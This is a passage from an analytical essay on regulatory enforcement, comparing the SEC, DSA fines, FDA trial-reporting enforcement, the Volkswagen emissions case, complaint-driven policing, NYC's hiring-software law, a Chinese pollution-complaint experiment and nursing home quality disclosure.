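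The best evidence of displacement in Velikonja's data comes from market manipulation, the category in which the SEC counts Rule 105 cases. The agency sued 117 defendants in court for market manipulation in fiscal 2012 and 56 in 2014, and Velikonja says that it was pursuing Rule 105 violations "in lieu of" penny stock frauds. But Rule 105 cases nearly always go to the agency's own judges, so the court figures roughly measure the rest of the category. The number of defendants sued in court rose again to 134 in 2015, which does not fit a lasting transfer of staff from fraud to technical breaches. Velikonja accepts that the study can't show how the SEC chooses its targets. Still, the timing of the sweeps is suggestive, because the agency filed most of the Rule 105 cases in September, the last month of its fiscal year.

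The late-filing cases are defensible too. Fraudsters use the shares of dormant companies in "pump-and-dump" schemes, in which they talk up the price and then sell. Between 2005 and 2014 the SEC cancelled the registrations of 4,075 companies, each of which fraudsters could have used this way. Velikonja thinks the agency deserves praise for this and objects mainly to counting the cases alongside fraud investigations.

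Bernard Madoff's fraud was the most expensive hidden failure of the same period. He claimed to invest clients' money in shares and options but ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones. Clients lost more than $17 billion of the money they had put in. Madoff confessed in December 2008. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) concluded that the agency had received "more than ample information in the form of detailed and substantive complaints" to justify a thorough investigation. It found no evidence that staff had improper ties to Madoff.

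The SEC's inspector general counted six substantive complaints about Madoff from 1992 onwards. The best known came from Harry Markopolos, an options specialist who had tried to reproduce Madoff's returns for a rival firm and concluded that they were impossible. He relied on figures that Madoff's own clients could see, and he named Madoff as the person responsible. Only proof was missing, and getting it would have taken little effort. American share trades settle through a central depository, so a request for its records would have shown that Madoff was not making the trades on the client statements. The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations without verifying the trading through an independent source.

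The second investigation, prompted by Markopolos's 2005 complaint, found that Madoff was managing clients' money without the required registration as an investment adviser. He registered in 2006. The staff later closed the case, satisfied that the violations they had found had been corrected, but the fraud continued until 2008.

The evidence doesn't show that pursuing late filings caused the agency to miss Madoff's fraud. The broken windows policy came five years after he confessed. Late-filing cases were already rising in 2005 and 2006, but nothing in the inspector general's account suggests that they took staff time away from the Madoff inquiry. The account describes inexperienced staff who took Madoff's answers on trust. Of the three rival explanations, "no law forbade it" clearly does not apply. The case falls somewhere between failure to detect and failure to pursue, since the agency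 had the accusation in its files for years but its staff never believed it enough to check. An agency that rewards quick results may well produce investigators who stop at the first breach they can fix, but that is a guess, which the inspector general did not test.

### Three fines under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets a single authority, the European Commission, enforce both kinds of duty against the same companies. The law applies its strictest rules to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Some of the duties concern what outsiders can see, such as a public repository of advertisements. Others require a yearly assessment of the "systemic risks" a platform's service creates, such as the spread of illegal goods or harm to children, and steps to reduce them. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide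 turnover.

The European Commission fined nobody under the Digital Services Act (DSA) for nearly two years after it opened its first formal proceedings. In late November 2025, the DSA Observatory was still asking what was taking so long in *Waiting for the DSA’s Big Enforcement Moment* (2025). Nine days later, on 5 December, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) and Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* both describe the three breaches covered by the decision. X sold its "blue checkmark" to anyone without verifying who they were, although users took it as a sign of identity. Its advertising repository was opaque and unreliable, and the company obstructed researchers who wanted its public data.

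Outsiders could witness all three violations. Anyone with a credit card could buy a checkmark, an analyst could try to search the repository, and a researcher whose application failed had the correspondence. By the end of 2025, the only fine under the Act had punished easily witnessed violations, and no inquiry into systemic risk had led to one. The Commission had settled its inquiry into the TikTok Lite app in August 2024 and part of its AliExpress inquiry in June 2025 by accepting binding commitments from the companies.

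Seven months later the record looked quite different.

| Company | What the Commission penalised | Proceedings opened | Fine | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Checkmark, advertising repository, researchers' access to data | December 2023 | €120 million, December 2025 | 24 months |
| Temu | Poor assessment of the risk from illegal goods | October 2024 | €200 million, May 2026 | 19 months |
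| AliExpress | Poor assessment and reduction of the risk from illegal goods | March 2024 | €550 million, July 2026 | 28 months |

By value, 86 per cent of the fines so far punish failures in handling systemic risk. The visible case, against X, was not clearly faster either. Its decision took five months longer than the one against Temu, according to dates in the European Commission's enforcement log. The fine amounts are weaker evidence than they seem, because they also depend on the company's size and how long the breach lasted. Bloomberg's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) called the X fine lower than expected.

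The Temu case shows how the Commission proved a failure of risk assessment. The law required Temu, an online marketplace, to put its assessment in writing, so the Commission could read it. According to Loyens & Loeff, the Commission found that the 2024 assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about Temu itself, and that it underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products. The Commission could also check the assessment against tests of goods that mystery shoppers had bought on Temu. A high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys posed hazards of medium to high severity.

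A customer could supply half of the proof by buying a toy and sending it to a laboratory, where it is easy to find out if the toy is unsafe. Only what Temu knew and did about unsafe toys was hidden. AliExpress, another marketplace, is a similar case. Corder (2026), in *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*, reports that the Commission penalised it for failing to deal adequately with unsafe and counterfeit goods, and that the company called the fine disproportionate.

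Progress has usually been slower where no test purchase is possible. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and against Meta's Facebook and Instagram that spring, all before it opened the Temu case. By early December 2026 neither company had received a fine. In preliminary findings, which are formal accusations that a company may answer, the Commission said that TikTok features such as infinite scroll and autoplay are addictive and that the company had not properly assessed the risk. Proving what these features do to a 14-year-old over a year is far harder than showing that they exist. On 3 December the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) added an accusation that Meta had not adequately assessed the risk of scam advertisements, a risk that remained largely unchanged across its first four annual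 reports.

X is the closest comparison because the company and the starting date are the same. In December 2023 the Commission opened proceedings over X's checkmark, advertising repository and data access, and over its handling of illegal content and manipulation. The Commission decided the visible matters, the first three, within two years, and in July 2026 it accepted X's plan to correct them. After almost three years, it had still not decided the matters of illegal content and manipulation.

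In January 2026 the Commission opened a further inquiry into X's recommender systems and Grok, X's built-in AI chatbot. Users had been asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including children, and the results appeared publicly on the platform. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, notes that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok, and that one had classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The harm was in public view, and an expert could see from the published reports that X had left Grok out. The Commission's log to early November lists no decision, and Vergnolle still treated the inquiry as open in December.

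Political pressure, as well as the difficulty of proof, may explain these delays. Vergnolle also describes intense pressure from the US government on the EU to enforce the Act less. Both companies fined for systemic risk are Chinese-run marketplaces, while X and Meta are American. TikTok fits this explanation less well, because it has Chinese origins and has not been fined. Three decisions in total are too few to separate the effect of politics from that of difficult evidence.

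The European record as a whole fits a weaker claim than the record in 2025 suggested. The fine for easily witnessed breaches came first, and fines for hidden ones followed where outsiders could buy part of the evidence. In the remaining inquiries, the Commission has named the risks and the Act plainly covers them, which suggests trouble with proof more than a failure to notice or a gap in the law. The X decision may make proof easier, because researchers need platform data to study systemic risks. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* reports that X's obstruction had undermined such research. In the terms of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, work on this visible breach supports work on the hidden ones.

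### Clinical trials that miss a public deadline

American law has long required the sponsors of most drug and device trials to publish their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a government website, normally within a year of collecting the main data. Anyone can see when a trial has missed the deadline, because the registry lists its completion date and the space for results is empty. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can seek fines of more than $10,000 for each day a violation continues after the agency gives formal notice.

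Late clinical trial results are easy to see but do not attract much enforcement, so visibility alone is not enough. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked every trial whose results were due under the rules in force since January 2017. Of 4,209 trials, 41 per cent had reported on time, and 64 per cent had reported by September 2019. Companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time compared with universities and other non-commercial sponsors. Compliance had not improved since mid-2018.

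The same research group runs a public website, the FDAAA TrialsTracker, which lists each overdue trial and its sponsor and adds up the fines the government could have imposed. The total ran into billions of dollars, but the government had imposed no fines.

The FDA sent its first formal notice in April 2021, more than thirteen years after Congress passed the law. The notice gave Acceleron Pharma, which had received a warning letter nine months earlier, 30 days to submit the results of a kidney cancer trial or risk a fine. By the end of 2024 the agency had published only a handful of such notices and had announced no fines. It writes to sponsors privately first, and many then submit their results, so the notices understate how much it does. But the agency sends letters to only a few dozen sponsors and takes no action on most overdue trials.

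Even here, the agency has to establish that the law covers the trial, that the sponsor has no valid extension, and who bears legal responsibility. This takes far less work than a fraud case. A website lists the violations and the law forbids them, so of the three explanations only "detected but not pursued" is left, and it applies to a violation that anyone can witness.

The SEC and the FDA face almost the same breach. A company owes the public a document by a certain date, and the register shows that it has not arrived. The SEC brought 132 cases over missing reports in a single year, while the FDA issued one formal notice in thirteen years. Both violations are easy to see, so the difference must come from something else, perhaps what each agency gains from a case. The SEC reports its total to Congress, and its defendants are mostly shell companies that don't show up to defend themselves.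 The FDA's main work is approving and monitoring medical products, and nobody judges it by the number of late sponsors it fines. Its defendants would include universities and drug companies with lawyers, some of them running trials that the government paid for.

This complicates the simple claim that violations get enforced when they are easy to prove. Easy proof makes a case easier to bring, but an agency that has no use for the case still won't bring it. Publication alone may not discipline an industry either. The trackers published every violation and named the violators, but a third of the results due were still missing.

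### How Volkswagen's software came to light

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the opposite case. From 2008 the company sold cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The cars controlled their nitrogen oxide emissions properly during the test but not on the road. No driver or pedestrian could tell, and the cars passed the government's own laboratory test, the usual way to prove a violation, because Volkswagen had designed the software to defeat it. Volkswagen is a clear example of the firms Heyes describes, which make themselves harder to inspect.

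The discovery began outside government. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, wanted to show that diesel cars could be clean and paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three of them on American roads. The engineers fitted portable instruments to the cars and drove one from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson and colleagues, 2014) reports that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so road conditions alone could not explain the excess emissions. Press reports put the budget at around $50,000.

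This showed that the cars' emissions were high but not why, and Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 the company recalled the cars for a software update. California's air regulator tested the updated cars and found they still exceeded the limit. The regulator and the Environmental Protection Agency then said they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company could explain the difference. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained a device to defeat the test.

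Regulators controlled whether Volkswagen could sell next year's cars, so the company had to either explain why its cars polluted more on the road than in tests or lose the sales. The regulators did not have to find the responsible lines among millions in the engine software. An OSHA inspector with a suspicious air sample has no such power, so the employer can wait for the agency to prove its case.

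In 2016 the company agreed to a settlement of up to $14.7 billion, mostly to buy back or repair cars and offset the pollution. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three crimes and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of the Volkswagen emissions control defeat device on US public health*, estimated that the excess pollution up to 2015 would cause about 59 early deaths in the United States. The $4.3 billion in penalties works out at about $73 million for each death, about eight times the $9 million or so at which American agencies typically valued preventing one. On Becker's arithmetic, fines at eight times the harm are about right if a firm has a one-in-eight chance of being caught. This is only a rough illustration, because the penalties also punished obstruction and fraud, and they leave out the cost of the buyback. Still,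 it suggests that American authorities do not go easy on hidden failures once they have proof.

Volkswagen's case closely fits the first explanation, failure to detect. The law had banned devices that defeat emissions controls for decades, and in 1998 the government settled with seven makers of truck engines over similar software. After that it paid more attention to how trucks performed on the road, but it still relied mainly on laboratory tests for cars. Regulators lacked measurements of cars' emissions on the road. Once they had them, they kept using them, and further cases followed, including one in which the engine maker Cummins agreed to pay a $1.675 billion civil penalty over devices in pickup trucks.

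Clinical trials show that easily seen violations don't always lead to enforcement, and Volkswagen shows that enforcement can reach a hidden violation if someone eventually finds a way to measure it. Volkswagen is in the records because a small research organisation, which didn't suspect fraud, happened to test the right cars, and Madoff is there because he confessed. The records leave out failures that nobody has found, so we can't use them to work out how often hidden violations are discovered or how large the tilt is.

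## What is missed when complaints decide where enforcers look?

Outsiders gave authorities early evidence against both Madoff and Volkswagen. Agencies routinely depend on such help because they have too few inspectors to watch everyone. In *complaint-driven enforcement*, an agency acts when someone reports a problem, while in a *programmed inspection* it chooses the site itself, either at random or by estimated risk. How an agency divides its visits between the two largely determines which violations it can find.

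### The case for waiting for the alarm

The classic defence of relying on complaints is McCubbins and Schwartz's *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), which compares two ways for the US Congress to supervise federal agencies. In "police patrols", Congress itself examines the agencies' work for problems. With "fire alarms", it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups report an agency that goes wrong. McCubbins and Schwartz argue that fire alarms are more efficient for Congress, so a legislature that rarely patrols has not necessarily given up supervising.

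The same reasoning applies to an agency that supervises firms. A tenant spends the whole winter in an unheated flat, while an inspector might spend twenty minutes there, and the agency doesn't have to pay the tenant to keep watch. The agency also avoids wasting visits on warm flats, and officials learn from complaints which problems people mind most instead of having to guess.

Complaint-based enforcement depends on the people affected seeing the harm, knowing that a rule forbids it and knowing where to report it. A tenant without heating probably meets all three conditions. People who live beside a chemical plant can't tell that a valve is untested, because a neglected valve has no smell and makes no noise. Bank customers may notice an odd charge without knowing that it is illegal. Even people who meet all three conditions may keep quiet, for example because they are tenants who fear their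 landlord.

Complainants have their own interests too. A firm may report a rival for minor violations, and a trade group may stay silent about a breach that suits its members. An agency can correct for this only if it can check what it hears. *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* describes a similar problem when politicians supervise regulators through easily obtained signals from the media, interest groups and unhappy constituents. It argues that regulators' decisions become biased and inconsistent when those signals are crude and the risks are complex.

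### Eleven tents on the way to one

In San Francisco, most police work on homelessness is a response to complaints. *Complaint-Oriented Policing* (Herring, 2019) begins with two officers driving to a complaint about a single tent under a motorway. On the five-minute drive, they passed eleven other tents that violated the same ordinance against "illegal lodging". They asked the man in the reported tent to move, he agreed, and they drove to the next call. They took calls in the order they came in rather than by seriousness.

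Herring, a sociologist, rode with the police, lived for months on the streets and in shelters, and analysed about 3.9 million records of calls to the city's 911 emergency and 311 city services lines. The lieutenant who led the police homeless unit estimated that complaints prompted more than 90 per cent of officers' encounters with homeless people.

Police dispatches for homeless complaints rose by 72 per cent, from 57,374 in 2012 to 98,793 in 2017. Reports of "homeless concerns" to the 311 line rose almost ninefold, from 9,590 to 84,486. But the number of people sleeping outside grew by only about 1 per cent between the city's counts of 2013 and 2017. Complaining had become easier and better organised. In 2015 the city's mobile app, which residents already used to report potholes and graffiti, added a category for homelessness and let them attach a photograph. The number of business improvement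 districts, where firms pay an extra tax for cleaning and security, grew from one in 2000 to fifteen in 2015.

Those districts cover 5 per cent of the city's land but accounted for 28 to 32 per cent of police dispatches for homelessness between 2013 and 2018, seven to nine times as many per acre as the rest of the city. Their staff patrolled the streets, called the police when people would not move, and in some cases knew the officers by first name. Residents who came to monthly police meetings also had an advantage. One captain told a frustrated caller that ringing 911 or 311 would only resolve the immediate problem, and asked residents to contact him personally.

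The comparison over time is better evidence than the map. Homeless people may well gather in busy commercial streets, so land area is a poor measure of need, and Herring gives no count of homeless people by district. A one-night count is also rough, and the same number of people could have become more noticeable if more of them used tents. Still, dispatches rose 72 per cent while the count rose 1 per cent, which is very hard to explain unless people had become more willing or more able to complain.

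An agency that sees only its call log can't tell when residents of one district report a smaller share of their problems than residents of another. Suppose two districts each have 100 blocked drains, and residents report 60 in one and 15 in the other. A city that sends out repair crews in proportion to calls will send four times as many to the first district, and its records will show that it met demand in both.

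Answering complaints also did little about the underlying problem. Officers mostly moved people along, which led to new complaints from the next street, and one officer called the work "a big game of whack-a-mole". The call records do not show what the police would otherwise have done with the time, so Herring's study is evidence that complaints steer enforcement, but not that they draw it away from more serious offences. The officers had already seen the other eleven tents, so the phone call gave them no new information about lawbreaking in the area and only determined which of twelve identical violations they acted on.

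### When the person complaining works there

Complaints can reach hidden failures if the complainant is an insider. American workplace safety law lets employees or their representatives request an inspection, and OSHA must inspect if it finds reasonable grounds to believe that a violation threatens physical harm. A maintenance technician can therefore report an untested valve that the neighbours know nothing about. The technician must know the rule and have some courage, since the employer may guess who called. The technician must also recognise the missed test as a violation. People close to a hazard don't always recognise a problem, as shown by the insulation workers who took their breathing trouble for granted.

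OSHA also schedules inspections of its own. Complaint inspections can find serious failures more often than these do and still miss most of the plants that have them. Suppose a region has 10,000 plants. Employees complain about 500 of them, and inspectors find a serious failure at 30 per cent of those, or 150 plants. The agency then inspects a random sample of the other 9,500 and finds a serious failure at 10 per cent of the sample. A complaint inspection is three times as likely to find a serious failure, but the sample implies that about 950 of the plants nobody complained about also have one. Complaints have therefore led the agency to only 150 of about 1,100 plants with serious failures.

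Without the random sample, the agency would know about the 150 but not the 950. A few random visits are therefore valuable even to an agency that mostly follows complaints, provided the inspectors have the time and skill to test the valve.

Random inspections also let researchers measure whether inspections work. Dangerous workplaces get more inspections, just as dangerous mines get more fines, so simply comparing inspected workplaces with others can mislead. To avoid this problem, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, compared California workplaces that the state's safety agency had picked at random with similar ones that it could have picked but did not. Injuries fell at the inspected workplaces.

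*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used an OSHA programme that had assigned some of its inspections at random. It estimated that OSHA could have prevented considerably more injuries with the same number of inspections by using predictions of injuries to choose workplaces. Random selection is a good way for an agency to learn, but one that already has decent data can probably do better by using it to choose where to inspect.

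Neither study compares programmed visits with complaint visits, so they don't establish that OSHA should answer fewer complaints. They do show that programmed visits can make workplaces safer, which someone who strongly favours relying on complaints might have doubted. Both studies also measure success by injuries, and a formula based on past injuries may do little better than neighbours' complaints at finding a plant where the emergency valve is stuck but nobody has been hurt yet.

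### New York's law on hiring software

New York City relied on complaints to enforce a law even though the people it was meant to protect could rarely tell when an employer had broken it. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants and employees seeking promotion. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on their websites, and tell candidates that they use it. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

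The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it picks 10 per cent of men and 7 per cent of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.7. American employment regulators often look more closely when a ratio is below 0.8, a convention called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, and leaves discrimination to other laws.

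A missing web page sounds like an easily witnessed violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes an attempt to witness it in the autumn of 2023, when 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a keen job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

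Wright and colleagues explain why nobody outside the companies can tell whether those numbers show mass disobedience. The law applies only if the software "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement, and the city's rules define this narrowly. The employer must rely on the software's output alone, give it more weight than any other single factor, or use it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one be covered, depending on how much weight their recruiters give the score. An empty web page may mean the employer has no such software, its lawyers have decided the law does not apply, or it is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not cover them.

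The published audits looked suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. Yet in interviews for a companion study, people who audit such software said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit of software covered by the law and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad result, because a published ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, which may cost far more than the city's fines. The interviews are hearsay about particular clients, but one employer in New York had removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 from its website before the students began looking.

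When the software rejects applicants, they usually get a form email and never learn how it scored anyone else. So the first condition for a useful fire alarm, that victims can see the harm, is almost never met. The enforcing agency, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), still waited for complaints. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". Auditors posing as people with complaints about hiring software called the 311 line, and 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State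 Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that an operator told one test caller to take the complaint to the employer who was supposedly breaking the law. Real complaints were extremely rare, and the department had not tried to find out why.

Better call handling would not have brought in many more complaints. Suppose biased software unfairly rejects 1,000 applicants, one in 100 of them suspects it, and one in ten of those has heard of Local Law 144 and calls the city. That is one call for every 1,000 unfair rejections. If three in four calls never reach the department, it hears about one in every 4,000. Fixing the phone line would only raise that to one in every 1,000.

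The department did review 32 companies on its own initiative and identified one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the quality of the bias audits and the independence of the people who carried them out. One company may account for several of these, but if all of them are real, the department found about one in seventeen. Anyone could download the documents it used, but it took an expert to see what was wrong with them. DLA Piper reports that staff had neither followed their own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office, which had the expertise.

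The choice of companies mattered even more than the quality of the review. Timko and Schmidt explain that the 32 names came from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers that had already published audits. The department was therefore checking employers that had complied with at least part of the law. An employer that used biased software and published no audit was not on the list, and applicants were unlikely to report it.

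Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller's auditors concluded that it had this power but rarely used it. The department answered that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources forced it to rely mainly on complaints. The point about resources may be fair, but the one about evidence is weak because the department heard from almost nobody and reviewed only employers that had posted audits.

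The city agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better routing of calls, proper reviews of bias audits, and demonstrations of the software where appropriate. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a way to find violators without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the auditors had identified.

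The department has since become much more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division under Commissioner Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It lists algorithmic decision-making among his priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees. The analytics division could in principle look for employers that should have posted an audit, which the department refused to do in 2025.

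However, the big cases of early 2026 concerned harms that the victims could see. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) reports a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties and nearly $1 million in restitution against an employment agency accused of charging immigrant job-seekers illegal placement fees. Someone who has paid an illegal fee knows how much they paid and to whom. Food delivery platforms agreed to pay more than $5 million over alleged breaches of the city's minimum pay rules. These were serious harms to people with little money, so the cases don't show misplaced priorities.

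The department's next AI rule follows the same pattern. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) describes a proposal that would make businesses tell customers when they are dealing with an automated system and give them the option of talking to a person. Any customer stuck in a loop of useless answers could report a breach, so complaints should work reasonably well here.

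### Complaints about Chinese factories

New York's experience shows what complaints miss, but it can't establish whether answering them takes effort away from other violations, a possible effect called *enforcer-side crowding out*. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) reports the best direct test of this, a nationwide experiment in China in which volunteers complained about some polluting plants but not others.

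China requires its largest industrial polluters to install automatic monitors, which send hourly readings to the local environmental bureau and to a public website. In 2020 the system covered 24,620 plants, which produced more than three-quarters of the country's industrial emissions. Regulators could see nearly every violation as it happened, but more than a third of the plants still broke a limit at some point in 2019. Most large plants already owned the equipment needed to comply and sometimes switched it off to save energy. Local officials had reason to overlook this because their superiors wanted economic growth.

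Hourly readings from the biggest polluters were free online, but members of the public seldom used them. During the eight months of the experiment, other citizens filed 271,859 pollution complaints, and only 5,478 of them, about 2 per cent, were explicitly about violations by monitored plants. Most were about bad smells or dirty water near people's homes. Some of those smells presumably came from monitored plants, but the bureaux told Buntaine and colleagues that they often could not trace a smell to its source.

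The experiment ran from May to December 2020. Each day the researchers used the readings to find plants that had exceeded their limits, and graduate students removed false alarms, such as spikes recorded after production had stopped. The response to a violation depended on the plant's randomly assigned group. For one plant in seven, the researchers did nothing. For five in seven, a volunteer complained privately, either to the regulator through a hotline, a website or a direct message, or to the plant by phone. For the remaining seventh, a volunteer posted the complaint on Weibo, a social media site similar to Twitter, and tagged the local bureau. The private and public complaints used essentially the same wording.

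| Change compared with plants left alone | Private complaints | Public complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a violation | 24% fewer | 62% fewer |
| Sulphur dioxide concentration in air emissions | Little change | 12.2% lower |
| Chemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution | Little change | 3.7% lower |

The improvement came almost entirely from plants that had broken the limits shortly before the experiment. The researchers found no sign that plants had tampered with their monitors. Each complaint took a volunteer less than five minutes. Few forms of supervision take less effort, so the result supports McCubbins and Schwartz on that point.

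The regulator's own monitors had already recorded the emissions described in these complaints. Officials learned only that somebody minded and, when the complaint was public, that other people might notice. The researchers tested the effect of public attention by paying a marketing company to add about ten "likes" and "shares" to half of the Weibo posts. Regulators were 40 per cent more likely to reply to those posts and about 65 per cent more likely to report an on-site inspection. Buntaine and colleagues attribute this to officials' fear that public anger could grow into protest and end their careers. In San Francisco, too, the police could see twelve tents and acted on one because someone had called about it. A complaint can therefore determine which known violation gets attention, even when it does not help an authority discover violations.

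If inspectors have a fixed number of hours, complaints about some plants should draw attention away from the others, which would then pollute more. To test this, the researchers assigned 95 per cent of the monitored plants in some cities to receive complaints after a violation, and 70 per cent in the rest. The higher share applied in 60 per cent of cities. If complaints did divert inspectors, the plants not assigned to receive them would commit more violations in those cities than in the others.

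They found no such increase. Violations at the untouched plants did not differ significantly between the two groups of cities. Nor did those plants' average air or water emissions, one of which was higher in the cities with more complaints and the other lower. Sulphur dioxide in the outdoor air, measured at separate government stations, was about 3.5 per cent lower in the cities with more complaints, though the statistical evidence for this difference is fairly weak. Buntaine and colleagues conclude that the gains at the targeted plants did not make the others worse, and that a lack of public pressure explains poor enforcement in China better than a lack of capacity does.

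This result is reassuring for anyone who expects visible cases to consume an agency's time, but the test was milder than it sounds. The volunteers' 2,941 complaints added only about 1 per cent to those that environmental bureaux already received, although for staff who dealt with monitored plants the increase was more than half the usual number. In the cities with more complaints, only one plant in twenty was left alone, or roughly 700 plants if they were spread evenly. With so few plants, and with violations rare on any given day, a modest worsening there might not have shown up in the statistics.

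The result also depends on inspectors having spare capacity. Chinese bureaux apparently had inspectors who could do more once they had a reason to. An agency whose inspectors are fully occupied may have to drop one case to take up another. Fear of unrest may also make Chinese officials more responsive to social media complaints than an American agency would be.

The experiment's greatest limit for studying hidden failures is that every plant, including those left alone, already had a monitor measuring its pollution. The experiment could therefore detect inspectors shifting attention from one factory's emissions to another's, but not between emissions and hazards that no monitor records. If inspectors answered the Weibo posts by putting off their checks of chemical storage tanks, the data would not show it. A plant that kept its emissions within the limits but stopped testing its emergency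 valves would have counted as fully compliant.

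## Do firms neglect the safety that outsiders cannot see?

The Chinese experiment measured only emissions, so it could not show whether plants neglected other hazards to cut emissions. To detect this *firm-side crowding out*, a researcher has to measure both what outsiders can see and what they can't, before and after outsiders start paying attention. Few data sets allow this. Data on American nursing homes come close, because inspectors check far more than the government used to publish.

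A firm may also have neglected hidden safety all along and keep neglecting it while its visible work improves. That can be dangerous, but it isn't crowding out, which happens only when hidden safety gets worse because the firm is busy with visible work.

### Report cards for nursing homes

In April 2002 the federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes that pay for most nursing home care, began publishing comparable scores for nursing homes in six states. It added the other states that November. The scores included the share of residents who were confined to bed or needed help with daily activities. Inspectors were already visiting each home about once a year to check roughly 190 aspects of it, and they issued a "deficiency citation" for anything below the minimum standard.

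Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that after nursing homes' quality scores began to be published, the homes improved on the aspects of care that the scores covered and got worse on those they left out. Lu found no evidence that the homes had cut staff or other inputs. Most likely, they moved effort from unscored care to scored care, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts when workers must divide the same hours between two tasks.

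Lu's companion paper, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, estimates the size of the change using records of 5,434 homes inspected between January and September 2002. Lu compared the difference between homes inspected before and after the scores came out in the six states with the difference over the same months in other states. The share of residents with bladder and bowel problems fell by about one percentage point, against an average of 4.6 per cent. The share confined to bed also fell, while the scores for depression and for help with daily activities did not change significantly. Meanwhile, inspectors issued about 1.2 more citations per visit.

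The extra citations concerned residents' quality of life and the administration of the home. Citations for aspects of nursing care that the scores left out hardly changed. Lu tentatively suggests that two effects cancelled out in nursing care. Unpublished aspects of care compete with published ones for nurses' time, but they also benefit from some of the same work. For example, a nurse who gets a resident out of bed more often may notice a sore that isn't scored. Work done to raise the scores does not help in this way with activities such as a music afternoon.

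Lu found that nonprofit homes had fewer citations than for-profit homes but shifted their effort just as much. In *Ownership and Quality in Markets with Asymmetric Information*, Ben-Ner, Karaca-Mandic and Ren (2012) found that for-profit homes in Minnesota provided lower quality on several measures, especially those that residents and families could not easily observe. Both findings can be true, since a nonprofit may neglect less to begin with and still respond to a published score.

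Lu's pattern could have other explanations. Homes could have improved their scores by admitting healthier residents, but Lu found no significant change in residents' health. They could also have falsified the scores, which rely largely on the homes' own assessments. The more recent *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* reports substantial underreporting on at least some measures. Falsification would make the improvement less impressive, but it wouldn't explain the extra citations, because inspectors issue those.

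A change in how inspectors worked is harder to rule out. If publicity had made them stricter about everything, they should have issued more citations for nursing care too, and they did not. But they may have relied on the new scores for nursing care and looked harder at everything else, which would have raised citations in those other areas even if the homes had changed nothing. The comparison also covers only six states and a few months, so it captures an early reaction and could have been affected by something peculiar to one or two of those states.

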